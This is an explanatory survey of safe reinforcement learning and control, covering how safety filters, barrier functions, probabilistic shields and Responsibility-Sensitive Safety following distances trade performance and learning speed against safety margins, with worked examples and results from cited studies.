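Even the largest safe set can be small, because its definition ignores how likely a disturbance is. Oh et al. maximise the expected return but define safety by the worst possible outcome. A gust of wind that occurs once in a billion steps therefore shrinks the safe set as much as the same gust would if it occurred on every step.

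Suppose the car facing a wall may meet wet patches where its brakes achieve only half their normal strength. It then needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, rather than 6.25, and at 6.25 metres from the wall it must be travelling no faster than 7.1 metres per second. A perfect filter enforces this limit on every approach, even if the road is dry 999 times out of 1,000.

The usual calculation also assumes that the disturbance acts after the controller. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the largest robust safe set is the solution to a game in which the disturbance reacts to each action the controller chooses. Suppose a drone in a narrow passage can cancel a sideways gust by leaning into it. It could always lean the right way if it sensed the gust before acting, but if the gust comes afterwards, any lean might be wrong, so the drone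 must stay out of passages where a single wrong lean would make it hit a wall. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) calls this a conservative notion of safety.

If the disturbances are real, the smaller safe set is necessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) explains that outside this set, some disturbance can always force a violation whatever the control policy, and that a safe set calculated without disturbances may not stay safe when they occur. But if the designer has assumed stronger winds or worse brakes than the machine will ever meet, the filter can be perfect for its model and still forbid harmless behaviour in reality. The lost return is formally attributed to the safety rule, because the filter adds no margin of its own, but it actually comes from the safety margin built into the model.

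Better data can reduce this loss when the rule tolerates some risk. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimated transition probabilities from samples and gave each a range that very probably contains the true value. They proved that their shield allows exactly the policies that meet the safety limit under the worst values in these ranges. As the number of samples grew, the ranges narrowed and the agents regained much of their return.

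More samples would not be enough to show that an agent meets a zero-tolerance rule. If a car completes a million braking manoeuvres without a skid, the true rate of skids could still be as high as about 3 in a million at the usual 95% confidence level. An absolute rule forbids any positive probability of failure, so someone has to decide from physics or engineering knowledge that certain events cannot happen, or exclude them from the conditions the guarantee covers.

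### Competitive games

When a robot competes against another, its safety and success both depend on what its opponent does. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to two-player games in which a player who breaks a safety rule immediately loses. It shares three authors with the original paper.

Their theorem concerns *Nash equilibria*, which are pairs of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Each player has a perfect filter that passes exactly the actions that keep that player safe whatever the opponent does. If two policies form an equilibrium in the filtered game, then their filtered versions form an equilibrium in the original game with both players restricted to safe policies. If one player could gain there by switching to another safe policy, its filter would pass all of that policy's actions unchanged. The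 player could then gain from the same switch in the filtered game, so the original pair would not have been an equilibrium.

This guarantee covers only opponents who also play safely. An opponent willing to risk a violation might do better, for example by charging at a robot whose filter is built for the worst case.

Wu and colleagues tested the approach with two simulated four-legged robots on a field 5.2 metres long and 3 metres wide. In the symmetric game, each robot tries to reach the other's end first. In the asymmetric game, one attacks a line and the other defends it until time runs out. A robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or is at fault in a collision. Because each robot's observations have 62 dimensions, the filters were again learned approximations, trained against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail.

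The comparison agents trained without a filter, using four common ways of discouraging violations. They then played both without a filter and with one added. Every method had five seeds and played 31,200 matches in each game. The table gives the percentage of matches won and the percentage in which the agent committed no violation.

| Training method | Filter in play | Symmetric: won | Symmetric: safe | Asymmetric: won | Asymmetric: safe |
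|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter during training | Yes | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| Episode ends at a violation | No | 56.0 | 84.2 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| Episode ends at a violation | Yes | 51.3 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 69.1 |
| Fixed penalty | No | 52.8 | 75.9 | 51.4 | 68.9 |
| Fixed penalty | Yes | 53.5 | 89.2 | 41.6 | 76.6 |
| Lagrange multiplier | No | 37.2 | 69.1 | 63.0 | 67.6 |
| Lagrange multiplier | Yes | 44.6 | 91.5 | 49.5 | 75.7 |
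| CPO | No | 37.6 | 65.3 | 22.3 | 46.9 |
| CPO | Yes | 40.5 | 84.3 | 30.6 | 71.4 |

The agents trained with the filter won the most matches in both games. In the symmetric game, their Elo rating, a measure of playing strength borrowed from chess, was 139, against 37 for the runner-up. That gap corresponds to winning about 64% of matches between the two. Against their strongest opponent, they lost 11 percentage points more matches than they won, while the other methods' agents lost 54 to 75 points more than they won against theirs. These figures probably understate how beatable all the agents are, because the opponents came from the same nine groups and nobody trained an opponent specifically to find an agent's weaknesses.

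Adding a filter only after training made most agents safer but did little to improve their results. In the asymmetric game, it cut the win rate of agents trained with episodes that ended at violations from 68.1% to 46.0%. Wu and colleagues explain that these agents kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them.

The filters were far from perfect. Agents using one still broke the rules in 8.5% to 31% of their matches, whereas a perfect filter would have prevented every violation in matches that started from a safe state. The high win rates therefore show that training with an approximate filter can work well, but they do not confirm the theorem. They also do not measure how much the rule reduces performance, because breaking a rule loses the match.

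Wu and colleagues also tested a real robot against a human in the asymmetric game, with ten trials in each role. The policy trained with the filter succeeded seven times as attacker and seven times as defender. The best results among the other policies were five and six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The CPO robot broke a rule in all ten of its attacks. As defender it broke none, but it never stopped the human from reaching the line.

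## How much performance do safety margins take away?

Nobody can build a perfect filter for most robots, so designers keep the robot some distance inside the true safety limit. This safety margin can take away none of the reward or most of it, depending on the task and the settings.

### Where margins come from

The car approaching a wall in the earlier example needs 6.25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second squared. If wear might reduce this to 6, the filter has to allow 8.3 metres. A distance sensor that can be wrong by half a metre raises the distance to 8.8 metres, and a delay of a tenth of a second before the brakes respond adds another metre. The filter therefore has to act 9.8 metres from the wall, 57% further away than a car in perfect condition would need. Each allowance is reasonable, but the filter applies all of them on every approach,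 as if the brakes, sensor and delay were always at their worst together. Worst-case assumptions about wind and slippery ground add to the margin in the same way.

Other margins simplify the mathematics. The largest safe set often has a complicated boundary, so designers replace it with a simpler shape that fits inside. The filter then forbids all the safe states between the simpler shape and the true boundary.

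If the designer estimates the model from data, having too little data also creates a safety margin. In experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, small samples sometimes made the ranges of possible transition probabilities so wide that no shield could meet the safety limit.

Errors like these can matter more when the tolerated probability of failure is close to zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a limit on how much return a shield can lose by overestimating the danger. The loss is at most e/(e + s) of the full range of possible returns, where e is the largest overestimate of the failure probability in any state, and s is the slack, which is the tolerated probability of failure minus the estimated probability for the safest policy. With e = 0.01, this limit is 17% if the slack is 0.05 and 91% if the slack is 0.001. Because the slack can never exceed the tolerance, the limit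 approaches 100% as the tolerance approaches zero, even if the estimate stays equally good. The real loss may be far smaller than these upper bounds.

### The rate setting of a barrier function

A filter based on a control barrier function h limits how fast h may shrink. In the simplest version, the limit is proportional to h itself:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh.

Here α is a single number the designer chooses. For a robot driving straight at a wall, h can be its distance d from the wall. This distance shrinks at the robot's speed, so the condition limits the speed to α × d. With α = 0.5, the robot can drive at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres from the wall, and up to half a metre per second when it is 1 metre away.

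If a robot always drives as fast as the filter permits, its distance from the wall shrinks exponentially, with d(t) = 10e^(−αt). Going from 10 metres to 1 metre takes ln(10)/α seconds, which is 4.6 seconds at α = 0.5 and 1.15 seconds at α = 2. Going from 1 metre to 10 centimetres takes just as long. This slowdown near the wall is a serious delay for a robot that has to plug itself into a charger there, but it hardly matters for one that turns round 5 metres away.

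The robot's braking ability limits how high the designer can set α, because the robot has to slow down as quickly as the speed limit falls. Staying on the limit requires braking at α²d, which at 10 metres is 2.5 m/s² for α = 0.5 and 40 m/s² for α = 2. Few robots can brake that hard. A robot that can brake at no more than 2.5 m/s² needs an α of 0.5 or less if it starts from 10 metres at the full permitted speed.

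Even the highest workable α leaves a margin. Braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, the robot can stop in time from any speed up to √(5d), which is 7.1 metres per second at 10 metres and 2.2 at 1 metre. A filter that enforced exactly this limit would let the robot cover the 9 metres between those points in 1.9 seconds instead of 4.6. The other 2.7 seconds are lost because the filter replaces a curved limit with a straight line. A barrier function based on the distance left over after an emergency stop would follow the true limit more closely, though the designer would still have to choose α.

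### The distance between cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) designed the rules so that the car never causes a crash, provided that other drivers stay within assumed limits. They argue that a rule against being in any crash would keep the car in the parking lot. The RSS rules can constrain any driving policy, including a learned one.

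The best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

The follower's speed is v and the leader's is w. The formula assumes that the leader suddenly brakes at B, while the follower accelerates at a throughout its reaction time ρ and then brakes at b. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds and a is 3 metres per second squared. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum distance, the formula also gives the number of cars a lane can carry.

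| Follower's assumed braking (m/s²) | Leader's assumed braking (m/s²) | Distance (m) | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 83 | 1,225 |
| 6 | 8 | 42 | 2,300 |
| 6 | 16 | 70 | 1,440 |
| 6 | Unlimited | 98 | 1,050 |

If the follower can brake at 6 m/s² but its filter assumes 4 m/s², the extra 41 metres of following distance are all safety margin, and they nearly halve the lane's capacity. If the follower can only brake at 4 m/s², it needs the full 83 metres to be sure of stopping in time, and the lost capacity is due to the safety rule itself.

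Of the 83 metres, 56 come from assuming that the leader brakes twice as hard as the follower. The reaction time accounts for 15, and the assumption that the follower speeds up during that time adds the remaining 12. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult test situations for self-driving cars, likewise attributes the caution in RSS mainly to the reaction time and the braking assumptions.

B is hard to choose because the follower cannot know how good the leader's brakes are. According to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), to rule out every rear-end crash, a car would have to assume that every vehicle ahead brakes like a race car and follow at extremely long distances. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if the leader's braking is assumed to be unlimited, the follower has to treat each car ahead as if it were standing still, which makes normal traffic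 impossible. They want regulators to set the values, so the size of the margin would partly be a political decision.

Published studies generally agree that RSS safety distances are long enough to slow traffic. Ahn and Kim (2022), in *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network*, report that most simulation studies found RSS safe but harmful to traffic flow. *Optimization of Adaptive Cruise Control Strategies Based on the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety Model* (2025) describes research in which two deceleration settings and the response time were the critical factors for flow, which fits the breakdown above. *On Safety Verification for RSS Longitudinal Safety Distance Using Prescan Simulator* (2023) proposes a shorter distance to reduce the harm to traffic flow.

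*Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025) also calls the original distance too conservative. It replaces the maximum acceleration in the formula and tests both versions on freeway driving recorded in Shanghai. In the example above, even assuming no acceleration would shorten the 83-metre distance by only 12 metres. Drivers rarely brake as hard as they can, so a shorter distance may never cause a crash in tests on recorded traffic and still be too short for the worst case.

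A designer also can't keep shortening the following distance by assuming better brakes for the follower. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) shows that the two cars can collide while both are still braking, even if the formula predicts that the follower would stop behind the leader. This can happen when the follower brakes harder than the leader, because the follower is still faster early on and closes the gap before its better brakes slow it to the leader's speed.

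A better fallback manoeuvre can safely reduce the margin. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) derives following distances for cars that can swerve as well as brake. At high speeds these are shorter than the RSS distance, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed while the time needed to move sideways by one car's width hardly changes. At low speeds, braking is better and the RSS distance still applies.

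A gentler fallback lengthens the stopping distance. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2019) propose a system for human drivers that brakes softly as soon as the gap becomes unsafe. If the braking takes one second to build up to 4 metres per second squared, stopping from 30 metres per second takes 127 metres instead of 112.5, an increase of about 15 metres. They compare their system with lowering a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, which lengthens journeys by 66% whether or not anyone is nearby. Their system acts only when another vehicle is too close. They expect it to prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes without disrupting traffic, but they estimated the 99% from the reliability of the sensors and did not measure traffic flow.

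### A racing filter that adjusts its own margin

Since a margin is most useful when something is likely to go wrong, a filter could widen it only then. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tested this idea in a simulator for F1TENTH, a racing series for cars a tenth of full size. Their filter measures the clearance the car would have if it braked to a stop while steering straight, fully left or fully right, whichever leaves the most. At each time step, the car may use up at most a fraction γ of this clearance. With γ = 0.08, the car needs at least 28 steps to reduce the clearance to a tenth of its initial value, and with γ = 0.55 it needs at least three.

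The adjustable filter moves γ between these two values according to how closely the current situation resembles what the driving policy has encountered before. A neural network trained on the policy's sensor readings reconstructs each new reading, and a large error suggests that the reading differs from most of the policy's earlier ones. The policy had learned on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners and was tested on three with much sharper corners, some of them to the right. With each filter, Borquez and Fisac ran 60 laps at normal grip, which the filter's model assumed, and 60 more at lower grip without adjusting the model.

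| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time (s) | Crashes, low grip | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 | 60 | – |
| Conservative (γ = 0.08) | 0 | 31.4 | 0 | 31.3 |
| Permissive (γ = 0.55) | 0 | 30.4 | 10 | 31.9 |
| Adjusted by confidence | 0 | 30.2 | 0 | 30.8 |

At normal grip, the larger margin added only one second per lap, or about 3%. The gap of roughly 7 seconds between the filtered and unfiltered cars is harder to interpret. The unfiltered time covers only the 15 laps that the car finished, and lap times from a policy that crashes on three laps out of four are not a useful measure of how fast a safe car could go. The filters were also correcting a policy that performed badly on these tracks, so some of the gap probably comes from the mismatch between the policy and the tracks.

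At low grip, the permissive filter crashed ten times, failed to finish two other laps in time, and had the slowest average on the laps it completed. Borquez and Fisac note that a permissive filter can let an unreliable policy run up to the boundary, where sudden interventions hurt performance. A larger margin can therefore save time if it leads to smoother corrections.

The adjustable filter had the best lap times in both conditions and never crashed. Borquez and Fisac call these results preliminary because the results come from one policy in one simulator. Even with no crashes in 60 laps, the true crash rate could be as high as 5% at the 95% confidence level. The confidence measure also cannot detect grip. It fell at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and low grip was also most dangerous there. On a familiar corner with an unexpected patch of oil, the filter would probably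 stay permissive.

### Allowing a small risk

Tolerating a small probability of failure can also make a filter less restrictive. Heck and colleagues measured how many of an agent's actions their shields allowed when the limit on that probability was above zero. For the agent trained to ignore safety on the larger of two drone-delivery grids, a shield built from records of its behaviour allowed 16% of its actions at a limit of 1%, no more than the zero-tolerance shield did, but 26% at 5% and 74% at 20%. In a task where a device serves requests until its battery runs out, the figures were 77% at zero tolerance and 79%, 85% and 91% at limits of 1%, 5% and 20%.

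For these reckless agents, a limit of 1% was almost as restrictive as an absolute rule. A timid agent on the smaller drone grid gained much more, with the share of actions allowed rising from 55% at a limit of zero to 83% at 1%. Without any shield, this agent would have failed only 1.4% of the time, so most of its chosen actions fitted within the limit. The reckless agent on the larger grid would have failed 91% of the time. A small allowance therefore mainly helps agents that are already nearly safe, though allowing more actions does not necessarily increase reward.

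Tolerating some risk also creates a difficulty that an absolute shield does not have, because whether an action is allowed in one situation can depend on what the policy would do in another. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe exit and a fatal one, and the rule allows a 50% chance of failure. A policy that would take the fatal exit in only one room, whichever it is, obeys the rule, but a policy that would take it in both rooms breaks the rule because it always fails.

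When the robot heads for the fatal exit in the left room, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the right one. Allowing both fatal exits permits a policy that always fails, but blocking either one interferes with a policy that obeys the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some policy that obeys it. At zero tolerance this conflict does not arise, because no policy that obeys the limit takes a fatal exit.

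### When a margin is nearly free

A margin does not reduce performance if the best safe behaviour stays clear of it. The required gap between cars does not matter on an empty road, but on a full one it takes up space that other cars could have used. Slower traffic can recover some of this lost capacity, though it makes journeys longer. With the cautious braking values of 4 and 8, a lane carries about 1,740 cars an hour at 10 metres per second, compared with 1,225 at 30, because the required gap shrinks faster than the speed.

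Pranger and Könighofer describe a safety margin that takes away almost no performance. Their agent crosses a grid with slippery tiles next to lava, and the shield makes it keep a minimum distance from the lava that depends on the tolerated risk. Agents with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% both got high rewards early in training. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava, with no penalty for extra steps, so a detour lowers its reward very little. The same margin would have lowered the reward more if every step carried a penalty.

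*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tested a shield that estimates the transition probabilities while the agent learns. The shield normally blocks an action if the risk of failure over a set number of future steps exceeds 5%. Looking further ahead makes it stricter, because the total risk over more steps must stay within the same 5% limit. Each entry below gives the final policy's average reward, followed by the probability that an episode was unsafe.

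| Steps ahead | Avoiding another aircraft | Choosing between two roads | Collecting rewards near a gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.50 (8.2%) | 9.57 (40.1%) | 24.61 (47.1%) |
| 50 | 14.89 (8.3%) | 9.57 (40.1%) | 19.36 (13.2%) |
| 100 | 14.89 (8.3%) | 5.12 (0.0%) | 8.27 (4.0%) |
| 200 | 14.89 (8.3%) | 5.12 (0.0%) | 1.24 (1.5%) |

In the aircraft task, making the shield look further ahead made almost no difference to reward or safety. In the road task, one road gives more reward but carries a risk that the shield misses when it looks 75 steps ahead or fewer. When the shield looks far enough ahead to detect the risk, the agent takes the safe road and gets about half as much reward. Most of that loss comes from the safety rule, because the higher-reward road really is dangerous.

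Safety margins reduce performance most in the gravity task, because the agent has to approach the danger to earn its reward, and later rewards are riskier to collect. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the failure rate was already below 5%. Doubling the lookahead reduced the failure rate by another 2.5 percentage points but took away 85% of the remaining reward.

Uncertainty about the environment also reduced reward in this task. With a lookahead of 100 steps, an agent whose shield used the true probabilities earned a reward of 19.86 with a failure rate of 4.5%. An agent whose shield used estimated probabilities earned less than half as much, 8.27, with a similar failure rate of 4.0%. Some of this difference may arise because the estimated shield changes during training, which forces the agent to adapt.

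Performance can also drop abruptly as a margin grows. A robot 50 centimetres wide has 20 centimetres to spare on each side when centred in a 90-centimetre doorway. A margin of 10 or 15 centimetres leaves the route open, but a margin of 25 closes it, and the robot has to take a detour or give up on reaching the room. Increasing the margin to 30 centimetres causes no further loss at this door. The steady rise in lost performance that Paternain and colleagues proved for average violation budgets therefore does not carry over to distances, and a designer who finds that two small margins don't reduce performance cannot assume that a slightly larger one won't.

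## Does zero tolerance slow learning down?

Safety rules and margins limit the return an agent can eventually achieve. A filter can also slow down or speed up the agent's progress toward that return. Ensuring that a policy obeys a strict limit takes more data than ensuring that it nearly does, and an agent that avoids actions that might be unsafe cannot learn from them. But an agent that never crashes wastes fewer episodes.

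### How much data a strict limit requires

Theorists measure learning speed by *sample complexity*, the amount of data an algorithm needs to guarantee a good policy even on the hardest problem of a given size. A constrained Markov decision process sets a limit d on the expected cost per episode, and the algorithm's final policy must earn an expected return within a small amount ε of the best possible within that limit. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the final policy may exceed the limit by up to ε, while *strict feasibility*�allows no excess.

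The difficulty of the strict target depends on the *Slater constant*, ζ (zeta), which is how far the safest policy's expected cost falls below the limit. If the limit is 25 per episode and the safest policy has an expected cost of 15, ζ is 10.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, proved that the relaxed target takes about as much data as learning with no constraint, whereas the strict target takes more, especially when ζ is small. They assumed a simulator that the learner can query about any action in any state, so it could find out what happens at the edge of a cliff without driving there. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, dropped this assumption. Their agent has to collect its data by moving through the environment, and it needs about

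- SAH³/ε² episodes for the relaxed target
- SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes for the strict target.

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. Each step's reward and cost lie between 0 and 1. Vaswani and colleagues' bounds have the same form, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of H.

On the hardest problems, no algorithm can do much better. The figure for the relaxed target equals the known minimum for learning without a constraint. For the strict target, Vaswani and colleagues proved a minimum for learners that have the simulator. That minimum also applies to an agent that has to move through its environment, because such an agent could be run inside the simulator.

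The strict target is harder because the learner has to estimate the cost more precisely than the return. Any estimate of the cost has some error, so a learner that must not exceed d has to aim for a slightly lower limit, d − Δ. This can reduce the return by an amount that depends on ζ, the gap between d and the safest policy's cost. Suppose the agent follows the best policy for the limit d in most episodes and the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of them. The average cost then falls to d − Δ or less, and the average return falls by at most H × Δ/ζ, because no episode's return exceeds H. To keep this loss below ε/2, the learner can lower the limit by at most εζ/(2H), so its estimate of the cost has to be about that accurate. Its estimate of the return only has to be accurate to about ε.

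Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so making an estimate H/ζ times as precise takes H²/ζ² times as much data. This is exactly the ratio between the two bounds. The table gives this ratio for episodes of 100 steps, with ε = 5.

| Slack of the safest policy (ζ) | Largest tightening of the limit | Strict bound ÷ relaxed bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.25 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 100 |
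| 1 | 0.025 | 10,000 |

The ratio depends on the slack per step. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2025) studied tasks that never end and measured cost as an average per step. Their strict bound is 1/ζ² times the relaxed one, where ζ is the slack per step. A slack of 10 over 100 steps is 0.1 per step, so the ratio is 1/0.1², which is again 100.

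Having several constraints may widen the gap. The upper bound on the data that Buckley and colleagues' algorithm needs grows in proportion to the number of constraints under relaxed feasibility, and to the cube of that number under strict feasibility. Going from one constraint to three would multiply the bound by 3 in the relaxed case and by 27 in the strict case. A better algorithm might need less data.

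### What the bounds mean for a filter

The ratio of 10,000 compares two worst-case guarantees, so it does not mean that a real agent would train 10,000 times longer. For a problem with 100 states, 4 actions, 100 steps and ε = 5, the relaxed formula gives 16 million episodes, but most problems of that size are far easier than the worst case. The formulas also omit constants and logarithmic factors.

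The strict target is also weaker than what engineers mean by zero tolerance. It limits only the expected cost of the final policy, so the agent may still break the rule in individual episodes. Liu and colleagues' final policy is a mixture that picks one of the policies from training at random, and some of those policies may exceed the limit if others stay far enough below it. The guarantee also doesn't cover each training episode, because Liu and colleagues let episodes below the limit offset episodes above it when they add up violations during training.

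The slack ζ cannot exceed the budget, so when the budget is zero the strict bound is infinite and gives no information. But an absolute rule does not necessarily take forever to learn, because the rule depends only on which events are possible, not on how likely they are. If the designer knows which transitions can occur, a program can work out the safe actions before training, without any data.

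Oh and colleagues showed that an agent behind the resulting perfect filter faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so the bound for learning without a constraint, SAH³/ε², also applies to it. In the worst case, then, obeying a known rule takes no more data than having no rule. The extra data in the strict bound is needed to find out what is dangerous, which a designer who builds a filter in advance has already done by other means.

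If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the agent cannot work them out from data alone and needs a further assumption, such as that similar places are about equally safe.

### Expanding a safe region step by step

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, used this kind of assumption in an algorithm called SafeOpt. It tries options, such as settings for a medical device, one at a time, and each option it tries must score at least h. SafeOpt starts with at least one option known to be safe and assumes that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance between options. If an option scores f, then every option within a distance of (f − h)/L is safe. Trying those options can show that others are safe, and the process continues until no new ones qualify. The options shown to be safe in this way form the *safely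 reachable set*.

Suppose a rover is exploring a strip of six squares. The ground gives way if its firmness is below 0, and firmness changes by at most 2 from one square to the next. The rover can measure firmness only on its current square.

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmness | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Safety follows from | Start | Square 1 | Square 1 | Square 3 | – | – |

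All six squares are safe. A firmness of 5 on square 1 guarantees at least 3 on square 2 and at least 1 on square 3. When the rover reaches square 3, it measures a firmness of 3, which guarantees at least 1 on square 4. But square 4 has a firmness of only 1, so square 5 could be as low as −1, and the rover has to stop. The best reward it can get is 3, although a perfect filter would let it get 10.

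Repeating the measurements would not help, because a strip with square 5 at −1 would look the same from the first four squares. Noisy measurements shrink the reachable set further. If the rover could determine firmness only to within 1.5, it could not establish that square 4 was safe either.

Sui and colleagues conclude that no safe algorithm can guarantee finding the best option overall. They proved that SafeOpt finds, with high probability, an option within ε of the best in the safely reachable set. Later methods have kept this goal. *GoSafe* (2021), a method for robots, guarantees the best option overall only if that option is in the safely reachable set, and *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines its target in the same way. On randomly generated functions, GP-UCB, an unrestricted algorithm, found options that were, on average, better than the best safely reachable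 one. More training cannot close this gap, so it comes from the safety margin rather than from slower learning.

SafeOpt can jump from any option to any other, but a robot has to pass through the states in between. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore adds two conditions to the safety requirement. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, visits a state only if the state is safe, the robot can reach it through safe states, and the robot can get back. The last condition rules out places such as a crater that a rover can enter but not leave.

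In simulation, SafeMDP guided a rover across a map of real Martian terrain, 120 metres by 70, with a crater and a steep hill. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees but did not know the terrain in advance. Within 525 measurements, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area. A version without the return condition soon got stuck. A version that ignored the slope limit drove over the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe action, which ended the run.

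A fourth version obeyed all the safety conditions but measured wherever it was most uncertain, without trying to enlarge the safe area. It explored only a small part of the reachable area in the same number of measurements. Sui and colleagues saw a similar problem with an algorithm that looked for high scores within the safe set. It sometimes got stuck because it ignored low-scoring options at the edge of the set that could have led to better ones. How much a filter slows exploration therefore depends partly on whether the agent deliberately explores the filter's boundary, which an ordinary reward-seeking agent has little reason to do.

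Both algorithms guarantee safety only with high probability, so neither is absolute. Turchetta and colleagues also used less cautious settings in their Mars experiment than their theorem requires, because guaranteeing safety over a whole run makes the rover very cautious. With the full guarantee, the rover would probably have explored less.

### Shields that adapt during training

Brorholt and colleagues' adaptive shield starts cautious and changes as data comes in. The designer specifies which transitions are possible, and the shield estimates a probability range for each one, normally updating these ranges every 1,000 episodes. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A *robust* shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the lower figure and allows it.

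A robust shield can block an action because there is too little data about it, which prevents the agent from collecting that data. Brorholt and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the agent ignore the shield whenever it explored at random, which happened on 5% of steps. An absolute filter cannot allow such exceptions. When the researchers limited random exploration to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. That route was good enough in some tasks, but the agent missed better routes in the gravity task and in another where an ant has to get past a predator.

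The gravity task shows how much reward can depend on risk. An agent with no shield earned a reward of 30.35, more than three times as much as one with the adaptive shield at its usual settings, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe, compared with about 4% for the shielded agent.

Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. Each entry below gives the final policy's average reward, then the probability that an episode was unsafe.

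| Episodes between updates | Getting past a predator | Reaching goals among sinkholes | Collecting rewards near a gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 (9.7%) | 78.71 (5.4%) | −2.32 (0.0%) |
| 500 | −10.46 (11.0%) | 84.78 (4.1%) | 2.95 (1.9%) |
| 1,000 | 5.27 (4.5%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 8.27 (3.9%) |
| 2,000 | 6.06 (4.0%) | 57.93 (3.6%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

In the gravity task, less frequent updates led to higher rewards. One possible reason is that a late first update gives the agent longer to explore. Before the shield has any data, every action looks unsafe, so the shield falls back on allowing any action that looks nearly as safe as the safest one. With no data to tell actions apart, it probably blocks very few. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because agents with frequent updates earned the most in the sinkhole task.

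Caution did not always make the final policy safer either. In a task where one aircraft must avoid another, some robust shields led to riskier policies than the optimistic ones did. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and gathers data on it. Less familiar routes then look riskier because their ranges are wider, so the shield keeps the agent on the first route even if a safer one exists.

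All these shields tolerate some risk. With zero tolerance, the designer could calculate the shield from the list of possible transitions alone, and the shield would never need updating. This would remove the vicious circle but make the shield stricter.

### How a filter can speed learning up

A filter can also speed up learning by keeping the agent alive. Suppose a task rewards only agents that survive for 100 steps, and an untrained agent has a 5% chance of crashing on each step. Without a filter, the agent survives all 100 steps in one episode out of 169 on average, so it rarely gets the reward. A perfect filter prevents every crash, so the agent gets the reward in every episode.

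The filter's advantage falls from a factor of 169 to 34 when measured in steps rather than episodes. The unfiltered agent's episodes last only 20 steps on average, so it needs about 3,400 steps to reach the reward once, compared with 100 for the filtered agent.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues report that shielded agents needed "orders of magnitude fewer episodes" to learn the arcade game Pac-Man and a task with service robots. They counted episodes, so the reduction in steps may be smaller. They had calculated the shield from a model of the safety-relevant part of each environment, so the agents did not have to discover the dangers themselves. This could also explain the faster learning on Oh and colleagues' Circle task, where unfiltered agents often hit the wall.

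In an experiment by Sui and colleagues, an algorithm that ignored safety explored well only when its mistakes did not end the run. The algorithms recommended up to 300 films to a user and had to avoid any that the user would rate below average. When each run ended at the first bad recommendation, GP-UCB, which ignores safety, failed much sooner than SafeOpt. When the runs continued, GP-UCB tried nearly every film in the safely reachable set, but it also recommended more films that the user disliked. The results were similar for electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats.

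### When each effect is likely to be larger

A filter is most likely to speed learning up if engineers can build it from a model they trust before training starts. The agent then starts with knowledge that an unfiltered agent would have to gain by crashing. The benefit is greatest when crashes are frequent and the reward comes late. It is small when an untrained agent rarely gets into danger, which may be why filtered and unfiltered agents learned at about the same speed on Oh and colleagues' Goal task.

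A filter is more likely to slow learning if the agent has to find out for itself what is safe, especially when the best rewards lie beyond areas that might be unsafe. The layout also matters. On the strip of six squares, a single weak square cut the rover off from the best reward. On a wider map with a firm route around that square, the filter would only have made the rover's journey to the reward longer.

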